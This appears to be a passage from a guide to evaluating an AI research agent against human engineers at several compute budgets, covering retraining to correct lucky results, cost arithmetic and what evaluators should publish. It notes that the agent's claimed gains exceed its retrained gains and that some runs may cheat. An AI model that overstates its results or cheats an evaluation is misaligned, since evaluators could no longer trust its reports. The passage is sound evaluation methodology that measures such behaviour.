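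The evaluator chooses three budgets, $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, and does four separate runs at each. The evaluator tells the agent its budget at the start of each run, because the agent may plan differently with more money. At the end of each run, the agent submits one training method.

To correct for lucky readings, the evaluator trains a model eight more times with each submitted method and averages only the new results. At five GPU-hours per training run, this costs $100 per method. The evaluator does the same with the engineers' method.

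| Budget per run | Average reduction in errors claimed by the agent | Average after retraining | Lowest and highest of the four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4.1% | 3.0% | 1.8% and 4.4% |
| $3,000 | 6.0% | 5.1% | 3.6% and 6.3% |
| $10,000 | 7.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% and 7.5% |
| Engineers, $10,000 | – | 8.0% | one project |

For the staffing decision, the engineers are the better choice at $10,000, since none of the agent's runs matched them. But at $1,000, the engineers would still have been reading, while the agent had already cut errors by 3 per cent. The company might do well to start with a cheap agent run and then hand the work to people. To find the budget at which people overtake the agent, the evaluator would need to know the engineers' progress at several points.

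The best of the four $1,000 runs cut errors by 4.4 per cent, but finding it took all four, which cost $4,000 in total. A single $3,000 run did better on average, so on this task the agent makes better use of one long attempt than of several short ones.

The results don't settle the safety question. The average rose by 1.1 points between the two larger budgets, but with four runs at each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so the agent may have levelled off or may still be improving. Four runs at $30,000 each would help to show which, but would cost $120,000. The test has cost $57,300 so far, excluding what the company paid for the engineers' work.

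To rank six models, the evaluator could give each of them four runs at $3,000 each, which would cost $74,400 including retraining. The evaluator would be wise to repeat at least the top two models at $10,000, in case their order changes.

The evaluator should then publish:

- the caps on money, GPUs and time, and how much of each every run used
- the number of tokens, how many were cached, and the prices paid
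- the harness, the model's reasoning setting, what the agent knew about its budget and what feedback it got
- the results of all 12 runs, including any that failed or cheated, and the reason each one ended
- the scores before and after retraining, and how many times the evaluator retrained each method
- the engineers' hours and GPU-hours, with failed ideas listed separately
- costs left out of the comparison, such as upstream research and the work of building the harness

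Some evaluators can't release full transcripts because doing so could reveal test questions or dangerous methods. They can still publish nearly everything on this list, since a token count or the reason a run ended reveals very little about the task.
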